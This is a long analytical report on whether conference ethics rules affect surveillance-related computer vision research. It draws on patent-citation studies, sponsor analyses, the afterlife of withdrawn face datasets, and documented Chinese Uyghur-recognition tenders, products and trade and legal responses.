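USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, adopted a stricter rule in 2025. It made an ethics section mandatory and rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior security researchers about such rules. Interviewees thought the rules' main purposes were to prevent harm and make researchers more aware of ethics. Several warned that too many rules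 would lead authors to comply mechanically, for example by having an AI model write the ethics section.

### Formulas or a habit of reflection

Critics have predicted since 2020 that ethics statements would become formulaic, and the EMNLP checklists suggest that for many authors they have. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), which calls for better statements, warns that researchers might treat its suggested list of harms as boxes to tick. Software can already draft checklist answers, so authors may soon have little to do themselves.

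Liu and colleagues suggest that statements may do harm, because an author who explains every year that misuse is somebody else's responsibility may come to believe it more firmly. They did not test this, and nobody else is known to have done so, but it fits the many statements that left the problem to practitioners or future research.

Supporters reply that the exercise of writing an impact statement matters more than the text. An author might spend an hour thinking about surveillance and then write two dull sentences, and analysing those sentences would miss the benefit. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) also describes the statements as a step towards researchers accepting social responsibility, since they can no longer presume that their work does more good than harm.

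The best available test of the habit argument came in 2021, when NeurIPS made the discussion optional. If writing one statement had given most authors a lasting habit, most would have continued, but they did not. The test is imperfect because the page limit also changed, many of the 2021 authors may not have written a statement in 2020, and one year is a short time to form a habit.

Hantke and colleagues searched papers from four leading security conferences for ethics vocabulary. Few papers used it until the late 2000s, but by 2024, before any of the four conferences required an ethics section, 22.3% did. Public scandals, new committees and conference guidelines all came during those years, so the rules may have contributed to the increase. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge that growth in research with human participants may also explain some of it.

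Formulaic statements can be useful in large numbers because, as Ashurst and colleagues note, they show which harms researchers in a field widely recognise and, by omission, which they neglect. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, collected 1,580 ethics statements from language technology papers and compared them with the concerns of 200 people they surveyed, including members of the public. Conferences could use similar comparisons to write better questions. A computer vision conference, for example, could ask whether a method sorts people into groups and who might want to do that. Those questions would be harder to answer with a stock sentence than a general question about impact.

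Conferences could also ask for these statements earlier. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors mostly described the effects of research they had already finished, when even a thoughtful author would have struggled to choose a different project. They suggested interviewing researchers about whether writing a statement had influenced their later research questions.

### Choosing other research

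*Abstracted Away* (2026), a first-person account by graduate students, comes closest to showing how ethical concerns can affect the choice of research. In the first month of their degrees, the students came across news reports on military uses of AI and a paper that traced computer vision research to surveillance. They grew more aware of the cameras on campus, especially where minority students gathered, and some changed their walking routes.

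They decided not to push ethics out of their research for the chance to work on particular topics with particular people. Some established researchers warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their field, because colleagues might then undervalue their technical skills. They described journalism and another team's research as the turning point, not a conference rule.

This account comes from only a few students, and people who write about their moral doubts are unlikely to be typical, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are. But it helps explain why an impact statement might have little effect on its own. Someone who turns down a project risks losing a supervisor, a publication or a reputation for technical ability, while an author who names surveillance as a risk in a finished paper loses almost nothing.

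## Tracing papers, datasets, patents and sponsors

Impact statements record the uses that authors expected, or were willing to mention, for their work. Patents, sponsor lists and the later history of datasets give some evidence of how the work was used. These sources cover far more research than the disputed papers on minority faces, but most of the large studies end before the conference rules could have had much effect.

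### From conference papers to patents

For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers presented at CVPR between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. The team took the links between papers and patents from an existing database. In a manual check, more than 99% of the database's links were correct, but the database included only 78% of the links that existed.

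Six researchers then read 100 papers from 2010 onwards and 100 patents citing them. They did this by hand partly because the field's jargon often hides that a method is for watching people, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. The table shows the most specific kind of human data they found in each document.

| What the document analysed | Papers | Patents |
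|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other data about people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Images or objects of no stated kind | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. The category is broad enough to include a paper on dividing a scene into objects because its example picture was taken inside an office. Without the places and the other data, the figures are still 71% for papers and 65% for patents. But a method that tracks a player's hands for a video game also extracts data about a body, and few people would call that surveillance.

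The researchers also looked for designs that left the data entirely under the control of the person recorded, and found none in the 200 documents.

They found that authors often used the word "objects" for people. One paper explicitly used the term for both things and human body parts. Another was presented only as an improvement to object classification, but tiny print in its first figure showed that the classes included "person sitting". A reviewer who relied on the abstract would have had no reason to send either paper to ethics reviewers, and a keyword search for "surveillance" might have missed them too.

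Kalluri and colleagues measured change over time among CVPR papers that at least one patent had cited. Surveillance patents cited 50% of the 664 such papers from the 1990s and 79% of the 2,327 from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

Most of that fivefold rise came from the growth of patenting in general. Patents of any kind cited 3.5 times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s, so the number cited by surveillance patents would have risen 3.5-fold even if it had stayed at half of that total. The rest came from the increase in that share.

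The pattern was widespread. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, 74% had most of those papers cited by surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. The subfields included background subtraction, which gait recognition relies on to separate moving figures from a fixed scene.

Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, listed Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as the institutions producing the most such research. None of them is a university from the disputed Uyghur cases. A campaign against individual papers on ethnic minorities therefore does not affect most of this research, though most of it has no special connection to persecution.

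### What makes a patent a surveillance patent

The team used keywords because there were too many patents, 23,000, to read closely. While reading their sample, the researchers noted words that indicated the targeting of people or the places they use. For each word, they inspected ten random patents containing it and dropped the word if it often meant something else. They dropped "store", for example, because it usually referred to computer memory. This left 57 words and phrases. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if its abstract or body contained at least one of these, and a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it.

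The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner", "ethnicity" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office", "street", "friend", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent for a robot gripper could qualify because it calls the gripper a hand, and one for an emergency brake because it mentions pedestrians. The published method describes no step for excluding phrases such as "on the other hand".

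Checking ten patents per word would catch a word that is usually misleading but could miss one that is only sometimes misleading. If a word were misleading in one patent out of five, there would still be an 11% chance that all ten looked right. Longer patents are also more likely to include one of the 57 words, so the measured share of surveillance patents would rise if patents became longer.

A paper counts as used in surveillance if at least one surveillance patent cites it, so papers cited by more patents are more likely to count. About 11,000 of the 23,000 patents (48%) were surveillance patents. If each patent citing a paper independently had a 48% chance of being one, a paper cited by one patent would have a 48% chance of counting, and a paper cited by three would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.52³). The share of papers used in surveillance could therefore rise from 50% to 79% without any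 change in the mix of patents, if each paper from the 1990s was cited by one patent and each paper from the 2010s by two or three. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which would work in the opposite direction. Reporting surveillance patents as a share of all citing patents in each decade would avoid the problem.

The keyword search also misses patents. "Gait", "race" and "person" are not on the list, so a patent on recognising a "moving object" by its walk would count only if it contained a listed word. Checking by hand, the researchers found data about people in 86% of patents, while the keywords caught 48%. The search probably undercounts surveillance as they define it, which is any gathering of data that can be connected to a person, but it greatly overcounts if surveillance means tracking by police or the state.

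A patent is also weak evidence of use. Many patented inventions never become products, and inventors and patent examiners may cite a paper as background without building on it. The study does establish that people who hoped to profit from tracking and recognising other people kept drawing on mainstream academic research.

The analysis by Kalluri and colleagues cannot measure the effect of the conference rules. Patents usually appear three to four years after the research they cite, so its comparison of decades leaves out papers from 2018 and 2019. The latest papers it compares date from 2017, two years before the Wiley paper caused an outcry and three years before NeurIPS required impact statements. Papers from 2021 and 2022 are now old enough for someone to repeat the analysis, but that would test CVPR's weaker rule, not the one at NeurIPS.

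### Who sponsors the conferences

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, compiled sponsor lists for 36 of the 42 meetings that CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, the three leading computer vision conferences, held between 2004 and 2024. After removing universities, publishers and other organisations that do not use computer vision, they had 469 companies and research institutes.

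They first looked for military or surveillance products on each sponsor's website. If they found none, they searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" or "surveillance". They also checked the sponsors against six public databases of companies that supply armies or provide surveillance systems.

Garcia and Katirai found documented military or surveillance ties for 206 sponsors, or 44%. They counted 136 as military, including any that also had surveillance ties, and 70 as surveillance only. The sponsors included the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and the US National Security Agency also gave money directly. About 30% of the 206, or roughly one sponsor in eight overall, did not mention these ties on their websites.

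Garcia and Katirai describe those companies as hiding their involvement, but their method can't show that, since a large company may not advertise every contract. The 44% figure also counts a company that makes missiles the same way as one that sells ordinary software to an army, though the researchers separately recorded whether such work was a sponsor's main business.

Their sources were mostly in English, so they probably undercounted Chinese companies' ties. DeepGlint, the sponsor at Imperial College London, had advertised its Uyghur recognition in Chinese. Even so, they found surveillance ties for 20 of the 64 Chinese sponsors (31%), compared with 30 of the 228 American ones (13%). American sponsors were much more likely to have military ties.

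Face recognition companies were the sponsors most often connected to surveillance, at 83%. That percentage may be based on only a few companies, such as five out of six, because Garcia and Katirai included any category with at least three sponsors.

The number of sponsors peaked in 2017 and then fell, before any of the conference rules existed. Sponsors with surveillance ties became more common from about 2014, as deep learning made face recognition more accurate. But Garcia and Katirai labelled each company using evidence they gathered in 2024 and 2025, regardless of when it had sponsored a meeting, so a company that sponsored CVPR in 2012 and began selling to the police in 2020 would appear as an early surveillance sponsor.

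The ethics rules apply to papers, so there is no reason to expect them to have changed who pays for exhibition stands. Sponsorship packages at ECCV 2020 cost between £5,000 and £17,500 and came with benefits such as exhibition space. These sums are too small to buy control over which papers a conference accepts, but the exhibition space gives companies a place to recruit researchers.

Military money can also support work that most people would welcome. Garcia and Katirai describe research on finding buried landmines, including one project that used drones to film trained honeybees, and trace its funding to a NATO programme. They acknowledge that one cannot tell from sponsorship whether particular research led to a particular weapon or surveillance system.

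### What happened to withdrawn datasets

Withdrawn datasets give a more direct test of whether researchers stop using something after criticism, because the withdrawal sets a date by which they should have stopped. The creators of DukeMTMC, a set of campus recordings, took it offline in April 2019, and NeurIPS's ethics panel later advised against using it. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of faces from the web, in the same month. An investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace had shown that many of its supposed celebrities were private individuals whose photographs Microsoft had gathered without consent.

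Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined how researchers used DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after the datasets were withdrawn. They sampled about 20% of the papers that cited either dataset, or a dataset or model derived from it, and read them to see which had used the data. In these samples, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses in the first full year after the withdrawals. Both are probably underestimates, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were not on their list.

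Most of this use involved derived versions of the dataset. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reported on 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of which used a derived version. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, which consists of images of single pedestrians cropped from the original videos. CVPR published some of these papers, so its reviewers had either not noticed the withdrawal or not objected to the data.

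The withdrawals gave researchers little guidance. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares six cases in which creators removed all or part of a dataset. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in Duke University's student newspaper for breaking the ethics board's rules, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. Microsoft, which removed MS-Celeb-1M, told a newspaper that its "research challenge is over". Within two months of the removal, someone uploaded the dataset to a file-sharing site for academics.

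Derived datasets can also use people's images in ways the original creators never planned. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. Three of the derivatives added labels for race or ethnicity. A photograph added to a face recognition dataset without the person's consent could then be used to train an ethnicity classifier.

Withdrawing a dataset has even less effect on models already trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories that offered face recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the withdrawal. Microsoft had allowed the dataset to be used only for non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories had licences that permitted commercial use. Anyone who downloads such a model can build on it without seeing the photographs, much as Anwar and Ul Islam built their ethnicity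 classifier on a network that others had trained.

As of 2021, the withdrawn datasets MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace still accounted for 14.6% of dataset use in face recognition research, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) selected papers by their results on three standard benchmarks, including the withdrawn DukeMTMC-ReID. By contrast, *Instruct-ReID* (2023) reported checking that none of its re-identification datasets had been withdrawn.

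Some researchers have turned to computer-generated pedestrians. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) cites the withdrawal of DukeMTMC-ReID and European privacy laws as reasons real recordings have become hard to collect. It describes several synthetic datasets, one with 8,000 characters, and proposes using an image generator to make more. The use of synthetic data is probably the clearest sign that the withdrawals changed research practice. It solves the consent problem only for training data, because the purpose is still to find real people in camera footage, and they have not consented to that.

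In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* introduced a benchmark for software that disguises faces. It used MegaFace and a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, more than seven years after Microsoft removed the original. The paper acknowledges that the dataset's origins have drawn scrutiny and that the people in its source photographs did not individually consent. This is more candid than the papers of 2020, and testing privacy tools is a better reason than most for using such data. But disclosure does not help the people in the photographs, which are still in circulation.

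Publishers can retract papers over the dataset they used if they choose to. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports on papers about neural networks trained to detect autism from a collection of face images. Two researchers told the magazine that facial features cannot be used to diagnose autism, so the findings were unreliable whether or not the subjects had consented. Editors cannot retract papers based on MS-Celeb-1M for this reason, because the face recognition systems they describe generally work.

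### Ethnicity recognition since 2020

Research on telling ethnic groups apart continued. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of software that infers personal traits from the area around the eyes, has a section on ethnicity. It reports 98.7% accuracy for one system on a well-known American face database and 97.4% for another that sorted infrared images of irises into three groups. These are laboratory figures, and accuracy was lower for pictures taken in everyday conditions and sorted into five groups.

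According to the survey, researchers created many of the databases for other purposes, such as face recognition, and added ethnicity labels later. Consent given for the original study may not cover the added labels. The survey also notes that there is no standard list of ethnic groups, so researchers choose their own categories. Its title mentions forensics and disinformation detection, which are easier to defend than border control or public security.

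*Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) belongs to a different line of work, aimed at making software equally accurate for everyone. Its bibliography includes papers on recognising Indonesian ethnic groups and on distinguishing Iranian from Asian faces. It lists the expression of concern about the Wiley paper rather than the paper itself, so a reader who follows the reference reaches the warning.

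Fairness research can use test photographs labelled by ethnicity or software that labels a stranger's ethnicity, and the two carry different risks. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained five face recognition models with different ethnic biases and examined which fine patterns in an image each relied on. It found that the patterns mattered to different degrees for different ethnic groups, especially in the more biased models. Such a study needs the labelled photographs but not the software.

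*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) used face software to study how drivers on an online platform fared depending on their ethnicity, which the platform's data did not record. The study first inferred each driver's origin from the name, which worked for about 81% of the sample, and then ran the software on the profile pictures. The software moved 5% of drivers with Arabic names, and 2.5% of those with French names, into the sub-Saharan African group. Using the software raised the minority share of the sample from 11% to 14%.

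This is a benefit, because a study of discrimination that misses a fifth of the minority drivers could reach the wrong result. Mistakes also matter less here than in policing, since some wrong labels may barely change an average, while a single one can harm a person whom the police stop. But the drivers did not post their pictures so that software could sort them by ethnicity. The study also shows that researchers in other fields can now use ethnicity recognition, so rules at machine learning conferences would no longer reach everyone who uses it.

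Work on fairness can also attract surveillance companies. Garcia and Katirai describe a competition at ECCV 2020 in which 151 participants tried to make face recognition accurate and less biased by gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, paid for the prizes of €1,000 and €500, and its staff labelled the photographs. The company's clients included the Israeli authorities, and its systems were used across the occupied Palestinian territory.

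Garcia and Katirai argue that a company whose software monitors Arab communities would naturally want it to work better on people who are not white. This is a plausible motive for AnyVision, but Garcia and Katirai do not show that the company used any competition result in its products. Fewer errors would also make Palestinians less likely to be mistaken for someone else, but would not protect them from being watched. Wiley's claim that research benefits from including more kinds of faces fits this competition much better than it fitted the Dalian paper, because participants were trying to reduce errors in recognising individuals.

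These papers show that the work continues in several forms. They are too few to show whether it has grown or shrunk, which countries now produce most of it, or whether it has moved to a different kind of venue. They also do not show any team presenting its old research under a new name. Detecting that would require following the same authors over several years.

### How to compare conferences with and without rules

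Someone who wanted to measure the effect of the rules could start with the share of papers on ethnicity recognition, or on surveillance more widely, at a conference that adopted a rule. Comparing the years before and after is not enough, because interest in a subject rises and falls for many reasons. The usual solution is to subtract the change at a similar conference that had no rule:

effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

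R is the share at the conference with the rule, C is the share at the other conference, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If the share fell from 6 to 3 papers per thousand at the first conference and from 6 to 5 at the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 2 per thousand.

The calculation goes wrong if authors respond to a rule by submitting their papers elsewhere. Suppose two conferences of the same size each publish 30 such papers a year, and a rule at one drives 20 of its papers to the other. The counts become 10 and 50, and the method gives an effect of minus 40, although nobody has abandoned a project. A useful study would have to count papers across all the main conferences and journals and follow individual authors between them.

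Some venues also publish too few papers on ethnicity recognition to give a clear result. A conference that normally published two a year would average ten every five years, but chance alone would produce five or fewer in about 7% of five-year periods. Even a drop by half would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers would probably have to count a broader category that included face, gait and person recognition, which would make the result clearer but less relevant to Uyghurs.

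Searching titles would not be enough to find the papers, since a paper with a general-sounding title can include an ethnicity classifier. Someone would have to check which datasets and labels each paper used, as Peng and colleagues and Kalluri and colleagues did for their samples.

A fall in publications in 2021 could be due to the outcry over the Wiley paper, the New York Times reports or the first NeurIPS rule, which all came within ten months. Conferences and publishers adopted their rules in different years, so a fall that followed each new rule would be hard to attribute to a single news story. Counts of published papers also leave out submissions that conferences rejected, which only the program chairs have.

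None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Kalluri and colleagues cover one conference and stop at 2020. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, analysed English-language papers on visual surveillance from 2015 to 2019. That analysis could serve as the "before" half of a comparison, although CSET notes that publication counts leave out classified work and unpublished company research.

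Withdrawn datasets would be easier to study than ethnicity recognition. Their names are easy to search for, their withdrawal dates are known, and the NeurIPS Code of Ethics has restricted their use since 2023. Researchers could count how often papers at NeurIPS and CVPR used DukeMTMC-ReID before and after the restriction. This would show whether authors obey a precise rule, but a fall would not mean less research on tracking pedestrians, because teams can train the same kind of system on computer-generated images of people.

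## What was deployed, and what stopped it

Tenders, contracts, test reports and product pages are better evidence than patents of what Chinese police asked for and bought. IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, found many of them online. These documents leave little doubt that Chinese companies offered Uyghur recognition and that police forces ordered it. Much less is known about how well it worked or what happened to the people it flagged.

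### What the police asked for

In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security for surveillance systems with face recognition. The draft listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions, according to *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for a people's tribunal in London. The ministry never issued the draft. A similar standard published the same year called for systems to detect "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming a group. Such features are officially only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards advised treating them as mandatory.

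Local tenders, including three from outside Xinjiang, were more explicit. The city of Yulin in southern China and a project in the north-western province of Gansu both wanted software that could label a face as Uyghur or Han. Suqian, in the east, asked for software that would check passers-by's age and gender, whether they wore glasses and whether they were Uyghur.

The buyers did not require high accuracy. IPVM reported that draft government guidelines from 2017 required only 70%, while guessing between two equally common groups would be right half the time. IPVM expected serious errors because the differences between faces are subtle and street video is poor.

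### What the companies offered

The table lists the main documents that link named companies' products to Uyghur recognition. The accounts come from IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) and its report on a Hikvision camera, the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), and The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023).

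| Date | Document | What it establishes | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2018 | Confidential test report by Huawei and Megvii | Megvii's "Uyghur alert" passed a test on Huawei equipment | Huawei called it "simply a test" with no real-world use; Megvii said it did not design products to label ethnic groups |
| April to November 2019 | Hikvision product page | Hikvision advertised a camera that told Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy | No comment; Hikvision deleted the page |
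| December 2019 and March 2020 | Dahua documents for police software | Dahua offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings" | No reply to the newspaper; earlier, Dahua had denied selling such products |
| December 2022 | Contract in Chengmai County, Hainan | A local government ordered a system that specified Hikvision's Uyghur detection | No reply to IPVM |

Huawei's reply is hard to check. On its online marketplace, Huawei offered a Megvii face recognition product and mentioned a joint test, but IPVM could not confirm that this was the same software. Huawei later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. But in July 2018, Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had applied for a patent on a system that would label a passer-by as Han or Uyghur, so Huawei had at least worked on the idea.

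Dahua's denial was weaker. In November 2020 the engineer Serge Bazanski found a value for Uyghurs among the face attributes in code that Dahua had posted online. Dahua removed the code and told a newspaper that it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later the Los Angeles Times described documents for Dahua's police platform that included warnings for "non-local Uighurs" and a category for "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". The Times could not establish whether any police force had switched these features on. According to Biometric Update, Dahua admitted in October 2022 that marketing text found by IPVM was authentic and called it an error.

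Uyghur recognition also had uses beyond street cameras. An Alibaba guide for programmers listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the checks in its service for screening online images and videos. According to Healy, the service could flag such content for review or removal. A similar guide from the cloud company Kingsoft showed a sample face with a 48.7% confidence score for being Uyghur.

American companies marketed to the same customers. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm used Dell's official account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition," according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025).

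The best evidence of use came from the New York Times, which reported in April 2019 that police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used a system 500,000 times in one month to screen whether residents were Uyghurs. By the end of 2020, IPVM had identified a dozen police departments that had deployed the technology.

### Shanghai, and the record to 2026

In June 2024 Table.Media's *How Shanghai uses AI cameras to monitor and track Uyghurs* reported that police planned to buy software that identifies Uyghurs in public places. The German outlet had five tenders, from Shanghai, Chengdu and Zhejiang province, according to the Indian news agency ANI. All five named Uyghurs and required an alert. The latest, from 2023, came from police in Shanghai's Xuhui district and covered 3,700 cameras.

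Accounts differ on whether the Xuhui system was running. Table.Media described a planned purchase, but an IPVM summary, which Turkistan Press reposted as *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* (2024), described a project "just implemented" at 14 police stations. IPVM relied on the project's documents, so nobody outside the police is known to have seen the system operating.

The police expected to capture 25.9 million faces a day in a district with almost no Uyghurs. If one face in a thousand belonged to a Uyghur and the software had the 90% accuracy that Hikvision once advertised, it would correctly flag about 23,000 faces a day and wrongly flag about 2.6 million. That is more alarms than any police force could respond to, and less than 1% of them would be correct.

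The tender also required the software to compare faces with a police database, which makes the system more practical. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so a match would expose most false alarms. The software's ethnicity label would matter mainly for people the database failed to identify, and for searching stored footage. In IPVM's summary, the police wanted to "track down unknown Uyghurs".

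The newest evidence comes from C4ADS, a research group in Washington that searched more than 346,000 procurement records from Hong Kong, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang for a 2026 report. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, translate one of the group's search terms as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This term is broader than the Uyghur labels in earlier tenders, but the published totals do not show how many contracts contained it.

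C4ADS flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and police were the buyers in 55 of them, according to Introvigne (2026) in *The Paper Trail of Repression*. C4ADS flagged any contract that contained at least two of 165 terms, which included "facial recognition" and "big data", so many of these projects may have had nothing to do with ethnicity. It also acknowledged that the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts, so the count may miss some. The Xinjiang records stop in April 2025.

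C4ADS (2026), in a separate study of data centres in Xinjiang, found that surveillance systems there could react to signs of ethnic identity. Those signs could come from identity records as easily as from faces, so the 2023 Xuhui tender remains the latest publicly known document to specify software that recognises Uyghur faces.

### Whether academic papers fed these products

Coda Story's reporters found no evidence that police or companies had used the Wiley paper, and the dates make it unlikely that the paper had much influence. Megvii's Uyghur alert passed its test almost seven months before Wiley published the paper online. The ethnic categories in the Dalian study also differ from those in the products. The study included no Han faces, and IPVM found no Tibetan or Korean recognition on offer in 2021.

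The 2016 conference paper on Uyghur and Han faces is a better candidate because its date and categories both fit, but no one is known to have traced it to a product.

Research institutions contributed in other ways. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was a joint applicant on the Huawei patent, and the founder of the gait recognition company Watrix had worked at its Institute of Automation. Hikvision grew out of a research institute of the state electronics group CETC, and Hikvision's chairman still directed that institute in 2021. A paper in an American journal is only one way for researchers in these positions to pass on what they know, and probably not the most useful one.

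Training data were a larger obstacle than methods. Healy estimated that a company would need thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour to prepare them. The Dalian dataset had only 100 Uyghur students. Police could supply far more, because their identity records already pair a photograph with an official ethnicity.

Hikvision may have labelled its own data. It advertised jobs labelling images and videos at a paramilitary police camp in Urumqi and accepted only Han applicants. When IPVM asked, Hikvision deleted the advertisements, denied that its "Xinjiang Research Institute" existed and said the jobs were to serve commercial customers. Healy could not establish which products the labelling was for.

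General face recognition research is the most plausible academic contribution. Healy is right that ethnicity recognition is a separate product that needs its own data, but it can be built on a face recognition network, as Anwar and Ul Islam's system showed. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that SenseTime and Megvii were among the companies that had used MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset Microsoft later withdrew. Both companies applied for patents that year on systems with a Uyghur category. SenseTime's example was a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". This does not prove that either company built its ethnicity classifier on Microsoft's data, but their engineers probably learned more about faces from that dataset than from any paper on Uyghurs.

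### US trade restrictions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, on its Entity List over the repression in Xinjiang. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company, but the listing does not stop Americans from buying its products. Huawei was already on the list for other reasons. IPVM noted in 2020 that the US had sanctioned Huawei repeatedly, but not over Uyghurs.

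The trade in Uyghur recognition continued after the restrictions. Dahua's police documents date from after its listing, and the Chengmai contract came more than three years after Hikvision's. That contract called for hardware from the American chip maker NVIDIA, which told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale" of its products. The buyer in Hainan was not listed, and The China Project corrected its article to clarify that the contract had not gone directly to Hikvision. A contractor can easily get around a ban on sales to named companies if it can buy the chips and the cameras separately.

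Some of the chips are also too weak to fall under the rules on advanced AI hardware. C4ADS described a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang run by a sanctioned paramilitary organisation. The buyers specified American processors, graphics cards and face recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfews. The chips were below the export control threshold. An ethnicity classifier needs little computing power once trained, and in 2018 Megvii's alert ran on a 2016 NVIDIA card.

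Restrictions may do more against ambitious systems. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, June 2026) describes a Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance while American restrictions were in place. The timing suggests that the restrictions slowed the company down, but there could be other causes, such as the difficulty of predicting who will become a dissident.

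A company like Hikvision could withstand losing its American customers. In 2019 IPVM estimated that about 5% of Hikvision's revenue came from the United States and more than 70% from China. C4ADS proposes checking where exported chips end up and making exporters more clearly liable. That would address the gap more directly than adding names to a list, but inspectors would need access to buildings in Xinjiang, which the Chinese government has little reason to grant.

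### Company promises

Hikvision has announced the end of minority recognition several times. In April 2019 an unnamed source told the New York Times that the company had begun phasing it out in 2018, but the camera page with the Uyghur label was online that month. According to IPVM, Hikvision told a Danish newspaper in 2020 that it had removed the function through a firmware update. In July 2022 it said again that it had stopped. Five months later, the Chengmai contract listed Uyghur detection as part of the "standard configuration" of a Hikvision product.

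A charitable explanation is that local officials copied an old specification into the contract after Hikvision had removed the feature. Hikvision could have said so when IPVM asked, but it did not reply. In its *Partner Letter* (2023), it again stated that it "does not offer ethnic minority recognition", this time in response to a claim that a university project it had won in Fujian included alerts about "ethnic minority students" during Ramadan. Even if that is true, a university could produce such alerts using only student records and face recognition.

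Hikvision's own review of its police contracts found that the wording of some contracts in Xinjiang singled out Uyghurs. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) described a recording of a private company meeting, which showed that Hikvision had known about the wording since at least 2020. Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador who led the review, warned that the "Western world" would not accept it.

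Public pressure worked faster than trade law, but it mostly changed what companies were willing to publish. Days after the Huawei story broke in December 2020, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his Huawei sponsorship and a communications executive at Huawei Denmark resigned. Huawei then promised to investigate. Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua each removed the document or code that had embarrassed them. Sellers have learned not to put the word "Uyghur" on a public website, so a shortage of newer product pages is weak evidence that the products are gone.

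### European and Chinese law

The European Union has banned some ethnicity recognition. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using systems that categorise individual people from biometric data to infer their race, religion or certain other traits. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The article lists race but not ethnicity, though a regulator would probably treat Uyghur recognition as covered.

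The exceptions are broad. Anyone may label or filter a lawfully acquired set of images, which allows researchers to test face recognition for bias. The Act also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". That probably lets police sort images they already hold lawfully, but it is less clear whether they could label passers-by. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act. Garcia and Katirai call the military exemption a "legislative void". Software built solely for scientific research is also exempt, so a European team could have produced the Dalian paper without breaking the ban.

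The Act also does not stop European companies from supplying police abroad. Tatlow and Feng reported that a subsidiary of the French group Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm print systems for the Hong Kong police. Those systems identify individuals and do not infer ethnicity, but the Act would not have blocked the export of systems that do, because it regulates systems sold or used in the EU. No fine under the biometric categorisation ban is publicly known. So far, the ban may mainly have discouraged products that few European police forces were buying.

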